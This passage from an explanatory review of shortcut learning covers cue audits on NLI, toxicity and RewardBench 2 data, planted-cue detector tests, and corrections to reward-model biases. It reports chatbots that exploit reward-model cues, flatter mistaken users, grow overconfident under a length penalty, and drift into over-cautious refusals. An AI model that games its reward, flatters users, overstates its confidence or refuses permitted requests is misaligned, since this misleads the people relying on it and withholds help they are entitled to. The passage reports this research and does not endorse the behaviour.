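The tenth cue was a premise with "always" or "every" and a hypothesis with "never" or "no". It had the highest odds ratio, about 10. Ravuru and Srivastava use it to show that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but it would be fairer to call the result undecided. The average drop was 7.4 points, about the same as for some of the confirmed cues. The test had only 27 edited pairs and, by their own calculation, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

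The confirmed effects are also less certain than they look. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. If a tenth of the MNLI edits really changed the correct answer, a perfect model's probability for the original label would fall by up to 100 points on those edits, or up to 10 points on average across all the MNLI edits, which is as large as several of the reported effects. The actual distortion is probably smaller, since the five doubtful cases were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". RoBERTa's predictions also barely changed for three of the cues, which suggests that the edits for those cues caused little distortion.

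Ravuru and Srivastava ran a control on film reviews, where the search found words such as "terrible" and "superb". The causal test confirmed none of them, as they had expected, because such words express the opinion that the label records. The models surely respond to "terrible", but their answers stayed the same because other words in the edited reviews were still negative. A negative result therefore does not show that the model ignores the word.

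For online comments that people had rated for toxicity, all ten cues passed. Six involved words for religious, ethnic or other groups, which a fair rating should not depend on. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, a drop of about 67 points, but insults are arguably what the raters were supposed to notice. A person therefore still has to decide whether a model should respond to the cues this method finds.

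#### What the search found in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched the six parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They ran only the discovery and statistical stages and did not test a reward model, so the results describe the benchmark's labels and can't show that any reward model uses these cues.

| Part | Rules that passed | Example | Answers matching the example |
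|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | 84% rejected |
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | 82% rejected |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic language | 89% chosen |
| Math | 4 | Offers to help solve the problem "step by step" | 86% chosen |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings | 47% chosen |
| Precise_IF | 0 of 95 | – | – |

Most answers in the benchmark are rejected ones, so the 47% for section headings counts in favour of an answer. In Focus, the reported odds ratio of 6.4 implies that only about 42% of the answers with 300 words or fewer were rejected, so length is a strong cue there. This cue favours short answers, whereas earlier reward models were biased towards long ones, and a model that simply penalised length would do well on this part.

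Some of the rules are probably not shortcuts. An apology often introduces a refusal, which may be the right answer to a safety question. In Ties, answers that named a Harry Potter house were more likely to be chosen. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to noise in one topic, but it may come from a question to which a house is a correct answer. Retesting each rule on held-out examples can't remove such a pattern if those examples include answers to the same question.

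In Precise_IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, none of the 95 candidate rules passed. Ravuru and Srivastava say that discovery alone can't show whether this part has no surface cues or has cues that their rules can't express. A true-or-false line of code can count headings but can't detect a condescending tone. With too few examples, discovery could also miss a weak cue.

### Planting a cue to test the detector

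A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found a cue that was there. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) test this by planting cues. They enlarge the training set by 20% with copies of existing examples, into which they insert made-up tokens that determine the label. Before testing any detector, they confirm that the model has learned the cue. It must be right on nearly all new examples with planted tokens, while a model trained on the original data must be right on only half of them. In their experiments, the figures were at least 99.7% and 50%, respectively.

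They then tested attribution methods, which rank the words of a text by their influence on the prediction. The hit rate is the share of planted tokens at the top of the ranking. One simple method, which measures how much the output changes when each token is changed slightly, had hit rates of 87–100% for BERT across three datasets and three kinds of cue. For an older type of network, its hit rate fell as low as 37%. Integrated Gradients, the method used to compare Strasbourg models with an expert's choices, had hit rates from 10% to 99% for BERT, depending on its settings and the cue.

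One method always found a single planted token in the older network, but it found only 35% of the tokens in long film reviews when the label depended on two tokens appearing together. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises studies of this kind for planting only extreme cues. A token that fixes the label every time is much easier to find than a phrase that makes the label slightly more likely, so auditors should also plant weak cues and cues spread over several words. They should also run the detector on a model without the planted cue to measure how often it raises false alarms. The hit rate still applies only to cues similar to the planted ones.

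### A worked audit

Suppose a science funder has a model that predicts whether its panel will fund an application. The example and its numbers are invented. The model uses the project summary, the applicant's record, the institution and the application form. On 1,000 past applications, half of them funded, it is right 78% of the time.

The auditors first check the dates of the project summaries. Summaries of funded projects come from the funder's website, where winners could revise them after the decision, while those of rejected projects are as submitted. When the auditors retrain the model on the submitted version of every summary, its accuracy falls to 71%. The panel never saw the revisions, so any accuracy the model gained from them was leakage.

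Next they train a baseline on only the institution and the applicant's record, and it is right 66% of the time. Comparing it with the retrained model case by case gives these counts:

| | Full model right | Full model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 570 | 90 |
| Baseline wrong | 140 | 200 |

The full model is right on 140 of the 340 applications that the baseline gets wrong (41%), which is worse than a coin toss. That would happen if the applicant's standing dominated its predictions. But in these cases the panel decided the opposite of what the applicant's standing predicted. If applicants with higher standing tend to have better projects, a model that used only the project might also do poorly on these applications.

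To find out whether the model uses the applicant's institution, the auditors take 400 applications and replace the institution's name with that of one whose applicants have a very different success rate. Two programme officers, who don't know the predictions, find that the change affects the merits in 40 cases, for instance because the project needs a telescope that the new institution lacks. Of the other 360 predictions, 72 flip (20%). Only 14 (4%) flip when the new institution has a similar success rate, so the model does respond to the institution's standing. Standing may also influence the 80% of predictions that stay the same, because the names of colleagues and laboratories remain in the text and could still indicate the original institution.

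An automatic search then proposes 300 rules. Twelve pass the statistical tests, and edits confirm that the model uses five of them. One is the phrase "Annex C", which appears only on forms from a year when the funder had extra money. This is a construction artefact that the first test couldn't have detected, because it dates from before the decision. Another is any mention of a pilot study, which may well belong to the merits because the panel's criteria include feasibility.

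Finally, the auditors plant ten weak cues, one at a time, and confirm that the retrained model uses each one. The search finds seven. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The test also doesn't measure how well the search finds other kinds of cues, such as a confident tone.

The auditors still can't say how many cues the search missed, or how much of the 71% would remain without the ones it found. They also don't know whether the panel favoured well-known institutions or those institutions submitted better projects, because the model would have learned the same association either way. To separate the two, the funder could have a second panel judge the same applications with the institutions' names removed.

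## Do the fixes remove shortcuts or replace them?

When an audit shows that a reward model overrates length, its developer can change the training data, adjust the scores or edit the model's internals. Each of these can weaken the link between length and score, but a chatbot trained on the corrected scores may behave no better, because it may start to exploit a different cue.

### How the corrections work

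The simplest correction is to balance the data. If the longer answer won 60 of every 100 comparisons, the developer can drop 20 of those 60, so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. Length alone then no longer predicts the choice. But this discards a third of the cases in which people chose the longer answer, including some in which the longer answer was better.

Another option is to leave the reward model alone and correct its scores. A regression on a sample of answers estimates how much the score r rises with length, and the developer subtracts that amount:

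b = Cov(length, r) / Var(length)

corrected score = r − b × length

Suppose b is 0.4 points per 100 tokens. A 500-token answer that scored 3.0 drops to 1.0, while a 200-token answer that scored 2.2 drops to 1.4, so the shorter answer now scores higher. Statisticians call this correction residualisation. Within the sample, the corrected scores have no correlation with length.

The regression doesn't show why long answers score higher. If a reward model gives one point per relevant fact regardless of length, but answers contain 0.4 more relevant facts for each additional 100 tokens, b is again 0.4. Subtracting it takes away credit that the longer answers earned. Adding the number of relevant facts to the regression would prevent this, but a developer who could measure that number reliably would have less need of a reward model.

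A reward model can also produce two scores from the same internal features. Training fits their sum to people's choices while pushing one score to correlate with response length and the other to be independent of it. The developer then discards the length score, which may also remove any real quality that correlates with length.

Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues that tested balanced data and separate scores. Each method reduced the correlation between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences. On prompts where length matters and annotators preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

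Other methods add training pairs. In a counterfactual pair, the developer edits an answer to separate the cue from quality, for instance by padding the worse answer until it is longer. In a tie, the two answers differ in the cue but are equally good, and each is labeled the winner half the time. If the model scores one of them two points higher, its average penalty is 1.13, compared with 0.69 for equal scores, so training pushes the model to ignore the cue.

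Steering works inside the finished model. Fein and colleagues ran reward models on long and short correct solutions to the same maths problems and averaged the final-layer activations (the numbers from which the model computes its score) for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from the activations h of each new answer:

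h′ = h − (p · h) p

For example, if h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The edit reduced the length biases in maths described earlier, whether a model had favoured long solutions or short ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar edit reduced the penalty for hedging. But Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm.

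### How one cue can replace another

Hedging usually makes an answer longer. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points per 100 tokens and deducts 0.3 for hedging, and a typical hedge adds 50 tokens. The hedged version of an answer gains 0.2 for length and loses 0.3, so it scores 0.1 less than the plain version. Once the developer subtracts the length bonus, the hedged version scores 0.3 less.

A regression on both cues would show that length no longer matters and that the effect of hedging is still −0.3. But the chatbot learns from the total score. If it hedged half its answers before training and β is 0.1, the formula for completed training predicts that it will give the plain version 73% of the time under the original reward and 95% under the corrected one.

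Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It can happen when two cues tend to occur together in a chatbot's possible answers and the reward model still responds to the second after the developer has suppressed the first. They tested it with the small Llama chatbot whose confidence and accuracy had stayed level under the plain reward. In further runs, four at each setting, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens.

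| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned under pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

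The larger penalty shortened the answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy intact. It also made the chatbot less accurate on trivia, more confident, and worse at signalling which of its answers were right. All three changes were statistically significant, although results varied across the four runs, giving a 95% interval of 29–52% for trivia accuracy. The smaller penalty's effects were at or near the threshold for significance, and sycophancy showed no clear trend.

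The experiment shows that a length penalty can do damage that a check on length would miss. It gives weaker evidence that the chatbot switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Stated confidence rose by four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and sounding more certain doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether confidence earned more reward under the penalty, or whether the chatbot refused more questions. They also used only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

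The penalty also did more than cancel a bias. Training without it lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the set-up capped them at 256, while the larger penalty left them 22 tokens shorter than they were before training. The penalty was a fixed amount rather than an estimate of the reward model's length bonus, so some of the damage may come from overcorrection.

Lamparth and colleagues cite another study in which chatbots trained with a length penalty drifted into over-cautious refusals. That study described the refusals but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Among replies to the same post, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for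 the model. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although it didn't clearly do so in the training experiment.

### Corrections that pass the test and fail in use

A correction can also fail without any second cue. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that subtracts a flexible curve instead of a straight line. For the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied, the method lowered the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But a developer who picks the best of 64 answers compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

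Suppose, for example, that answers to essay prompts average 600 tokens and score 5, while answers to factual questions average 100 tokens and score 3. Across prompts, the score rises by 0.4 points per 100 tokens, even if the reward model ignores length when it compares two essays on the same subject. Subtracting that amount gives the model a new preference for the shorter essay.

The effects on the selected answers were mostly small. After adjusting for length, answers selected by the corrected reward beat those selected by the uncorrected reward in 48.2% and 48.7% of comparisons for two of the models, and in 50.1% to 51.2% for the other three. The largest loss was in maths, where accuracy with the AllenAI reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

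Steering did better on the same test, winning between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models. For the AllenAI model it won only 46.2%, worse than the curve. Average maths accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from the older DeBERTa model.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove a general limit on tests of this kind. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting chatbots. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case. In the second, quality improves but another cue gets worse. In the third, another cue gets worse and quality doesn't improve. In the fourth, quality falls and no other cue changes. Every score computed on the test answers is identical in all four cases, even one that uses the true quality of each answer.

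The proof shows that no benchmark of fixed answers can guarantee success, but such benchmarks can still be informative. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of noise and used the other reward models to judge the answers that resulted from each. A reward model's benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.75 with answer quality under best-of-N selection and at 0.61 with answer quality after reinforcement learning.

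### Methods that report success

#### Training on ties

New preferences from the same source would link the same cues to the winning answers, but ties break that link. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which ties to use. Its experiments with language models use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability.

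If m is the gap between the scores of two tied answers, the tie corrects the model with a strength proportional to tanh(m/2). A tie with no gap has no effect, and a gap of two points produces a correction about three times as strong as a gap of half a point. The most efficient method is therefore to train first on the ordinary pairs, then retrain with the ties that have the largest gaps.

In one test, a small Llama model chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a random quality factor determined which was better. Seven other details, such as the building's age, were positively correlated with quality in training but negatively correlated with it in the test. With 500 ties chosen by gap, the model was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second test, safe answers usually had more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in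 the test. The model scored 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

An earlier paper by Moya's group proved, for a simplified model, that ties reduce reliance on such cues. These tests support the idea, but the researchers had planted every cue, and the ties covered all of them. They reported accuracy on prepared choices and didn't measure unlisted cues or the quality of freely written answers. Real ties are also harder to make. If shortening an answer always removes its hedges, a tie teaches the model only that the two changes together shouldn't affect the score. The model could then keep a length bonus of 0.2 and a hedging penalty of 0.2, because they cancel out.

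#### Reweighting the training pairs

DynaCF, the method from Liu and colleagues, keeps the original pairs but gives less weight to those that depend on presentation. During training, it runs the counterfactual edits described earlier on each chosen answer, neutralising its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. The average margin shift, plus a surcharge for flipped preferences, gives a sensitivity s:

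weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the chosen answer's lead shifts by 0.3 points without flipping, the pair keeps 70% of its weight. The timing of the weight calculation matters because a model develops its shortcuts during training. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench was 38.5%, below the 41.3% without any correction.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, choose weights for training pairs by their expected effect on a benchmark. They sample many slightly altered versions of a trained reward model. If the versions that fit a training pair better also make smaller errors on hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should reduce those errors. They call this estimated effect a susceptibility. They then solve for the weights that should improve results on hard pairs and worsen them on easy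 ones, and retrain the model with those weights.

The table shows percentage accuracy on RM-Bench before and after each correction. Presentation favours the better answer in easy pairs and the worse answer in hard pairs, and is matched in normal pairs. The last row, for Ye and colleagues' method PRISM, gives only the corrected model's scores.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
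| DynaCF, smaller model | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 |
| DynaCF, larger model | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 |
| Susceptibilities, three targets | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
| Susceptibilities, fifteen targets | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 |
| PRISM | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 |

None of the corrections closes the gap between easy and hard pairs. After DynaCF, the smaller model is still 41 points better on easy pairs than on hard ones, down from 50. Some of its gain on hard pairs seems to be a general improvement, since its accuracy also rose by almost four points on pairs with matched presentation. Liu and colleagues tested the kinds of presentation they edited but didn't test a separate list of other cues, and they haven't used the corrected reward model to train a chatbot.

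With three targets, one for each difficulty level, susceptibilities reduced the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs from 45 points to 17. The model lost about as much accuracy on easy pairs as it gained on hard ones. That isn't necessarily a bad trade, because some of its correct judgments on easy pairs had depended on presentation. However, Wang and colleagues chose the weights using the model's errors on RM-Bench, so its scores there are not an independent test. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets. It fell by 4.3 points with fifteen targets, which also separate RM-Bench's subject areas.

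The three-target version also caused accuracy to collapse on safety prompts that a chatbot should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced the collapse largely to a small group of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. They could see the problem because RM-Bench scores those prompts separately. Their main results are benchmark accuracies, which don't show how a chatbot trained on the corrected reward would behave.

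#### Correcting several cues at once

PRISM measures length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and uses GPT-4o to rate properties such as sycophancy. For each cue, a kernel converts the difference d between two answers into a similarity, exp(−d²/ω²), which is 1 when the answers match and approaches 0 as they diverge. The parameter ω sets how quickly it falls. Training requires a slightly larger score gap between answers with similar cues, where the cues can't explain the choice. It also penalises correlations between the scores and each cue. The cues include helpfulness, though it is hard to see why a reward should be independent of helpfulness.

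Ye and colleagues report near-zero correlations between PRISM's scores and length, tone and sycophancy on RM-Bench, but PRISM is right on 91% of easy pairs and 47% of hard ones. A near-zero correlation across a whole benchmark can hide a preference between answers to the same prompt, as it did with the flexible curve. RM-Bench also varies Markdown formatting, which isn't on PRISM's cue list, so the model may still be using formatting.

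Ye and colleagues did test PRISM on chatbots. They used it to pick the best of eight answers from a Gemma model and, separately, to label answers for DPO training. In both cases, the resulting answers won more comparisons against GPT-4's than answers obtained with a standard reward model or two earlier corrections, and their length stayed moderate. This is better evidence of improvement than a benchmark of fixed pairs. But length was the only cue they reported for the chatbots' answers, and a language model judged the comparisons, so a chatbot could have won some of them by being more flattering.

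Such gaps are typical of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed. They found that quality fell in at least one setting for five of the corrections. Another twelve improved the chatbot's answers, but the studies didn't report what happened to a stated set of other cues. The remaining 13 studies didn't measure the quality of a chatbot's answers. The twelve may well be real successes, since a successful correction would produce the same evidence.

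Mathematical guarantees exist, but they depend on strong conditions. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a model can in principle recover the factors behind an answer that are independent of a named cue. If the cue is length and thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness isn't independent of the cue, and the model may lose it. They also prove a guarantee for a version that needs no named cue and instead looks for what several annotators' preferences have in common. This version requires that every annotator use all the legitimate factors and that no irrelevant factor influence every annotator. If every annotator likes lists, the method will treat lists as part of quality.

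### What an evaluation has to contain

To show that a correction removed a shortcut, a developer needs to train two chatbots from the same starting point, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, or use each reward to pick the best of many answers, which takes less compute. Either way, the developer should compare the two sets of answers on the targeted cue, other cues chosen in advance, and quality. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Questions with known answers are a good test of quality, because a judge that shares the reward model's biases could miss a drop in quality.

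The test prompts should include some where the cue matters for good reasons, such as requests for a detailed explanation. Bu and colleagues found the worst failures on such prompts, and an average over all prompts could hide them.

The comparison also has to account for the spread of the scores. Subtracting a cue usually changes the spread, which acts like a change in β. If the spread shrinks, the second chatbot will stay closer to its starting point and may write shorter answers for that reason alone. Reporting the spread before and after the correction shows any change, and rescaling the scores can remove it.

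If quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying weaker corrections, such as subtracting only a quarter or half of the estimated length bonus. If one of these gives better answers than the original reward, the full correction went too far. If none does, the correction probably removed real information about quality. They also recommend repeating the evaluation with a chatbot from another model family, because the same correction can work with one starting model and fail with another.

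No list of cues is complete, so a chatbot can pass the test for every measured cue and still have switched to relying on one that nobody checked. Lamparth and colleagues would therefore limit the claim to "no substitution within the measured panel".

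## When is a predictive cue a wrong reason?

A developer who subtracts a length bonus from a reward, or hides a country's name from a model that predicts court rulings, has already decided that the cue shouldn't count. The developer can't get that decision from the data, because the cue helps predict the verdict whether or not it should count. The decision depends on the purpose of the prediction and on how much of a judge's thinking the stated merits cover.

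### Three standards

A litigant deciding whether to settle wants to know how the court will rule. They can legitimately use any cue available before the ruling, including the assigned judge's habits. Leaving out a cue because it shouldn't matter makes the litigant's estimate worse without making the court fairer. Medvedeva and McBride argue that developers should train and test a system on the material its users will have when they need the forecast. Someone preparing an application to the European Court of Human Rights has their own account of events and the national courts' rulings, but not the summary that the court may write later.

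Forecasts that use judges' names can also expose a court's faults by showing how much the choice of judge matters. But Medvedeva and McBride repeat a warning that lawyers might start to base their strategy on "factors other than the legal merits of the case". For example, a firm could turn away strong claims in a city with strict judges.

A system that advises or replaces the judge has to meet a stricter standard and rely only on the merits of the case. Santosh and colleagues give the example of an accused person's race, which may predict a verdict but is not a lawful ground for one. Relying on race would be wrong even when the system's output matched the ruling, because the defendant is entitled to a decision on the evidence. Medvedeva and McBride add that the system would have to give legal reasons, since litigants otherwise couldn't tell on what basis to challenge it. They know of no verdict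 predictor whose explanations are grounded in law, concern future rulings and have passed a suitable test of soundness. They oppose any use of these systems to decide cases, as do Medvedeva and colleagues, who point out that such models can't deal with new legal developments.

Both standards assume that people can write down the merits, but people may judge by more than they can state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. The inspectors had apparently learned something from their colleagues that the code didn't contain. A model trained on thousands of verdicts might learn it too. If so, the accuracy that the stated criteria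 don't explain would reflect real judgment, and discarding it would make the model a cruder judge than the people it imitates.

### The respondent state

In Strasbourg cases, the forecaster's standard and the merits standard collide over the respondent state, the country that the applicant is complaining about.

Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, introduced the benchmark whose paragraph numbers were later found to reveal many labels. They assumed that an unbiased model should not rely on nationality, gender or age. To test whether their models did, they used software to replace every name it recognised with a tag, so that "Kharkiv" became "LOCATION", then trained and tested the models on the masked text. Macro-F1 fell by less than one point for three of the models and from 82.0 to 80.1 for H-BERT. They took the larger drop as a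 sign of bias.

The country may matter more than these small drops suggest, because masking names leaves other clues to it in place, such as terms peculiar to one legal system. Masking also leaves most of the stock sentence about the applicant's lawyer, which predicts the label by itself, so a model that loses the country can use that sentence instead. Masking also removes more than demographic information, including the names of prisons and police units. In one case, police officers had beaten the applicant for several hours, and a model put weight on "Kharkiv" and "District Police Station". Those words might have signalled Ukraine, but they also help to show who was responsible.

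Medvedeva and colleagues deliberately kept the names in their comparison of forecasting with classification. They argue that some countries are "notorious violators of specific rights" and that the judges know this. They accept that removing the information is understandable in a system that makes decisions. Santosh and colleagues trained their model to hide the state. They say a judge won't decide a case differently just because it is against a particular government. In their view, the correlation arises because applicants bring certain complaints more often against a few governments.

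Hiding the state lowered every prediction score that Santosh and colleagues report, by 0.3 to 2 points across four related tasks. Hiding the length of the file or the spurious words raised some of the scores. The differences are small and reported without error margins, but they suggest that the state carries information about the verdict that the model couldn't fully replace. Hiding the state also, however, raised agreement with the experts' choice of paragraphs by 0.9 to 1.8 points on the test files.

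An invented example shows how knowing which state is involved can help predict rulings even when the state doesn't influence them. Two states each face 100 complaints about prison cells. For both states, the court finds a violation in 90% of the cases about small cells and 30% of those about larger ones. Small cells account for 80 of the complaints against state A and 20 of those against state B. State A then loses 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of its cases, and state B loses 42%. Knowing the state therefore improves predictions a good deal, but only for someone who doesn't know the cell size. A model that relied on the state would underrate the chances of an applicant held in a small cell in state B, which are really 90%. Here a litigant and a court would both be better off with a model that used cell size.

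The two standards conflict when the state still predicts the ruling among cases with the same recorded facts. Suppose 95% of complaints about small cells succeed against state A and 85% against state B. The judges may be reacting to state A's reputation, or they may be drawing on earlier rulings that found its prisons badly overcrowded, which a lawyer could reasonably cite. Santosh and colleagues mention prison overcrowding as a pattern specific to particular states. A forecaster doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but someone advising the court does, and they can't work it out from the verdicts alone.

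The dispute continues in *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark that treats the respondent state as a sensitive attribute alongside the applicant's gender and age, and divides cases into East European ones and the rest. However, hiding the state from a model wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. The model could still make more errors for one group, for instance if that group's files recorded less of what the court needs to know.

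### What stated criteria miss

Spangher and colleagues measured how far people's verdicts go beyond criteria that can be put into words. They gathered 2.8 million texts with verdicts people had reached in the ordinary course of events, such as editors' choices for a homepage, decisions to accept research papers and upvotes on jokes. They built 42 prediction tasks from these texts. The court rulings discussed earlier appear only in an appendix.

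For most tasks, the researchers compared models with different access to the text. One model used only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. The criteria model also received a language model's scores for each text on standards stated in words, such as whether every step of a proof is justified. The full model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned directly from the texts and verdicts. The researchers used several automatic methods to propose criteria and estimated how much a longer search would add.

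An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, so the share of the predictable preference that stated criteria capture is

(AUC of criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

In one task, the models predict which stories from a Reddit writing-prompt forum get at least ten upvotes. The share captured by stated criteria is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%. For upvotes on jokes it is about 85%, though the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest things to explain. In general, stated criteria captured the largest share where experts picked a few winners and the smallest where a whole community voted.

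### Auditing the full model

The full model might perform better because it uses shortcuts, so Spangher and colleagues also searched for spurious cues. They used channel tests to look for features that measure something other than the quality of the text, such as the time of posting. In one of these tests, they shuffled the words of every text. A shuffled story has no pacing, so if a criterion called "pacing" still separates popular stories from unpopular ones after the shuffle, it must be measuring something like vocabulary or length.

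Path tests check whether a feature predicts the verdict only through another variable. For example, horror prompts might attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes. First-person narration would then correlate with upvotes overall, but not among horror stories. Finally, a language model decides whether each feature measures the work's quality or only its collection, selection or context. A second model settles disagreements.

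To check the audit, Spangher and colleagues added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others. They wrote two criteria that detected the mark, one of them disguised as a point of comic craft. The audit caught both, and its statistical tests flagged none of 112 criteria already classed as genuine. But those tests also flagged only six of 68 features already classed as spurious, leaving the rest to the language model's review. Most of the audit's removals therefore rest on a language model's opinion. The researchers call the review a declared commitment rather than a test, because no statistic can show whether a community values length.

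The audit listed 70 spurious cues for the stories. Spangher and colleagues subtracted the effect of these cues from the full model's score, using the same kind of regression used to correct rewards for length. As they removed more cues, the AUC fell from 0.79 and levelled off between 0.73 and 0.74. Subtracting shuffled versions of the cues, which carry no information, lowered the AUC by only 0.008, so estimation noise accounts for little of the drop.

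The three most predictive cues were choppy paragraphs, frequent blank lines and the amount of dialogue punctuation. Whether these are shortcuts is debatable, since a writer may use short paragraphs to set the pace. Paragraphing is listed as a spurious cue, but one of the strongest program-run checks for the same stories treats it as craft, scoring paragraph structure as a sign of how the plot develops.

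The size of the remaining gap depends on which model gets the benefit of the doubt.

| Comparison for story upvotes | Criteria model | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.127 |
| Spurious cues subtracted from the full model | 0.665 | 0.737 | 0.072 |
| More criteria from other search methods, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones | 0.712 | 0.792 | 0.080 |
| Both adjustments | 0.712 | 0.737 | 0.025 |

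The last row combines two adjustments that Spangher and colleagues report separately. The combined adjustment is probably too strict, because the regression also removes any real quality correlated with the cues. Still, a gap of 0.025, unlike one of 0.127, does not suggest a large body of unspoken judgment.

Stories are among the clearer cases. After Spangher and colleagues subtracted spurious cues in 13 tasks, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria model in only three. In one of those, about comments on proposed regulations, the lead was 0.005, which is within the noise. They regard the other ten results as uninformative because the subtraction may have removed real quality. That is fair, but it also means those ten results are not evidence of unspoken judgment.

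### Unspoken judgment or an undiscovered shortcut?

Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have but can't put into words. They call what remains a gap and acknowledge that their case for tacit knowledge consists of ruling out other explanations. The difficulty is that the gap can have several parts:

full model's lead = unspoken judgment + criteria that the search missed + undiscovered shortcuts

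Recorded verdicts show only the combined result of the considerations behind them. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, so an experienced editor might have been able to state some of what the search missed.

Some shortcuts turned up late. Readers examining press releases on which the full model had done much better than the criteria model noticed that the issuing company mattered. Comparing releases only within the same company reduced the gap in predicting news coverage from 0.107 to 0.065, although only eight companies had releases with both outcomes. Spangher and colleagues also withdrew a task on patents after an audit found a label leak. The input included the document that the patent examiner had cited, but only for applications with one of the two outcomes.

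For the stories, timing is the biggest concern. A predictor given only a story's posting time and position in the thread has an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model's, even though the full model is given the story's text. Early stories probably get more readers, and their authors may write differently. Adding timing to the subtracted cues cut the gap from 0.097 to 0.037, a reduction of 62%. Comparing only stories with similar positions in the thread reduced it by about 30%. The researchers had set a 50% reduction as the threshold for accepting timing as the explanation. They applied it to the second method, where timing fell short, but timing would have met the threshold under the first.

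Another experiment shows that most of the lead over the criteria model doesn't depend on layout. A language model described each story in 60 words without seeing the votes, and Spangher and colleagues trained a new model on the descriptions. Its AUC was 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories and 0.665 for the criteria model. The descriptions therefore preserved 77% of the lead without the stories' blank lines and punctuation. They did keep subject and genre, so the new model could still have used a shortcut based on those. The result also complicates the idea that readers' judgment is unspoken, because a short description can include most of the predictive information that the criteria miss. Perhaps readers can easily say what happens in a story they like, but not why they prefer it to another.

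#### Controlling for a cue changes the question

Comparing only stories of the same genre would remove any shortcut based on genre. But the model would then predict which story readers prefer within a genre, such as horror, instead of which they prefer across all genres. Spangher and colleagues accept that adjusting for length, topic or genre changes what the model predicts.

In their data on news homepages, the task is to predict which articles editors place near the top. Balancing the topics lowered the AUC from 0.984 to about 0.753, because editors usually put breaking news and disasters first and lifestyle articles further down. But putting an earthquake above a recipe is news judgment, perhaps the most basic kind. A model trained on balanced topics instead predicts how editors rank two disaster stories, so its lower score doesn't show that topic was a shortcut.

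Length raises the same problem with stories as with chatbot answers. High-scoring stories were 30% longer than the others before Spangher and colleagues balanced the lengths. Balancing may have removed a shortcut or part of the readers' judgment, and the AUC can't show which.

#### What evidence could separate them

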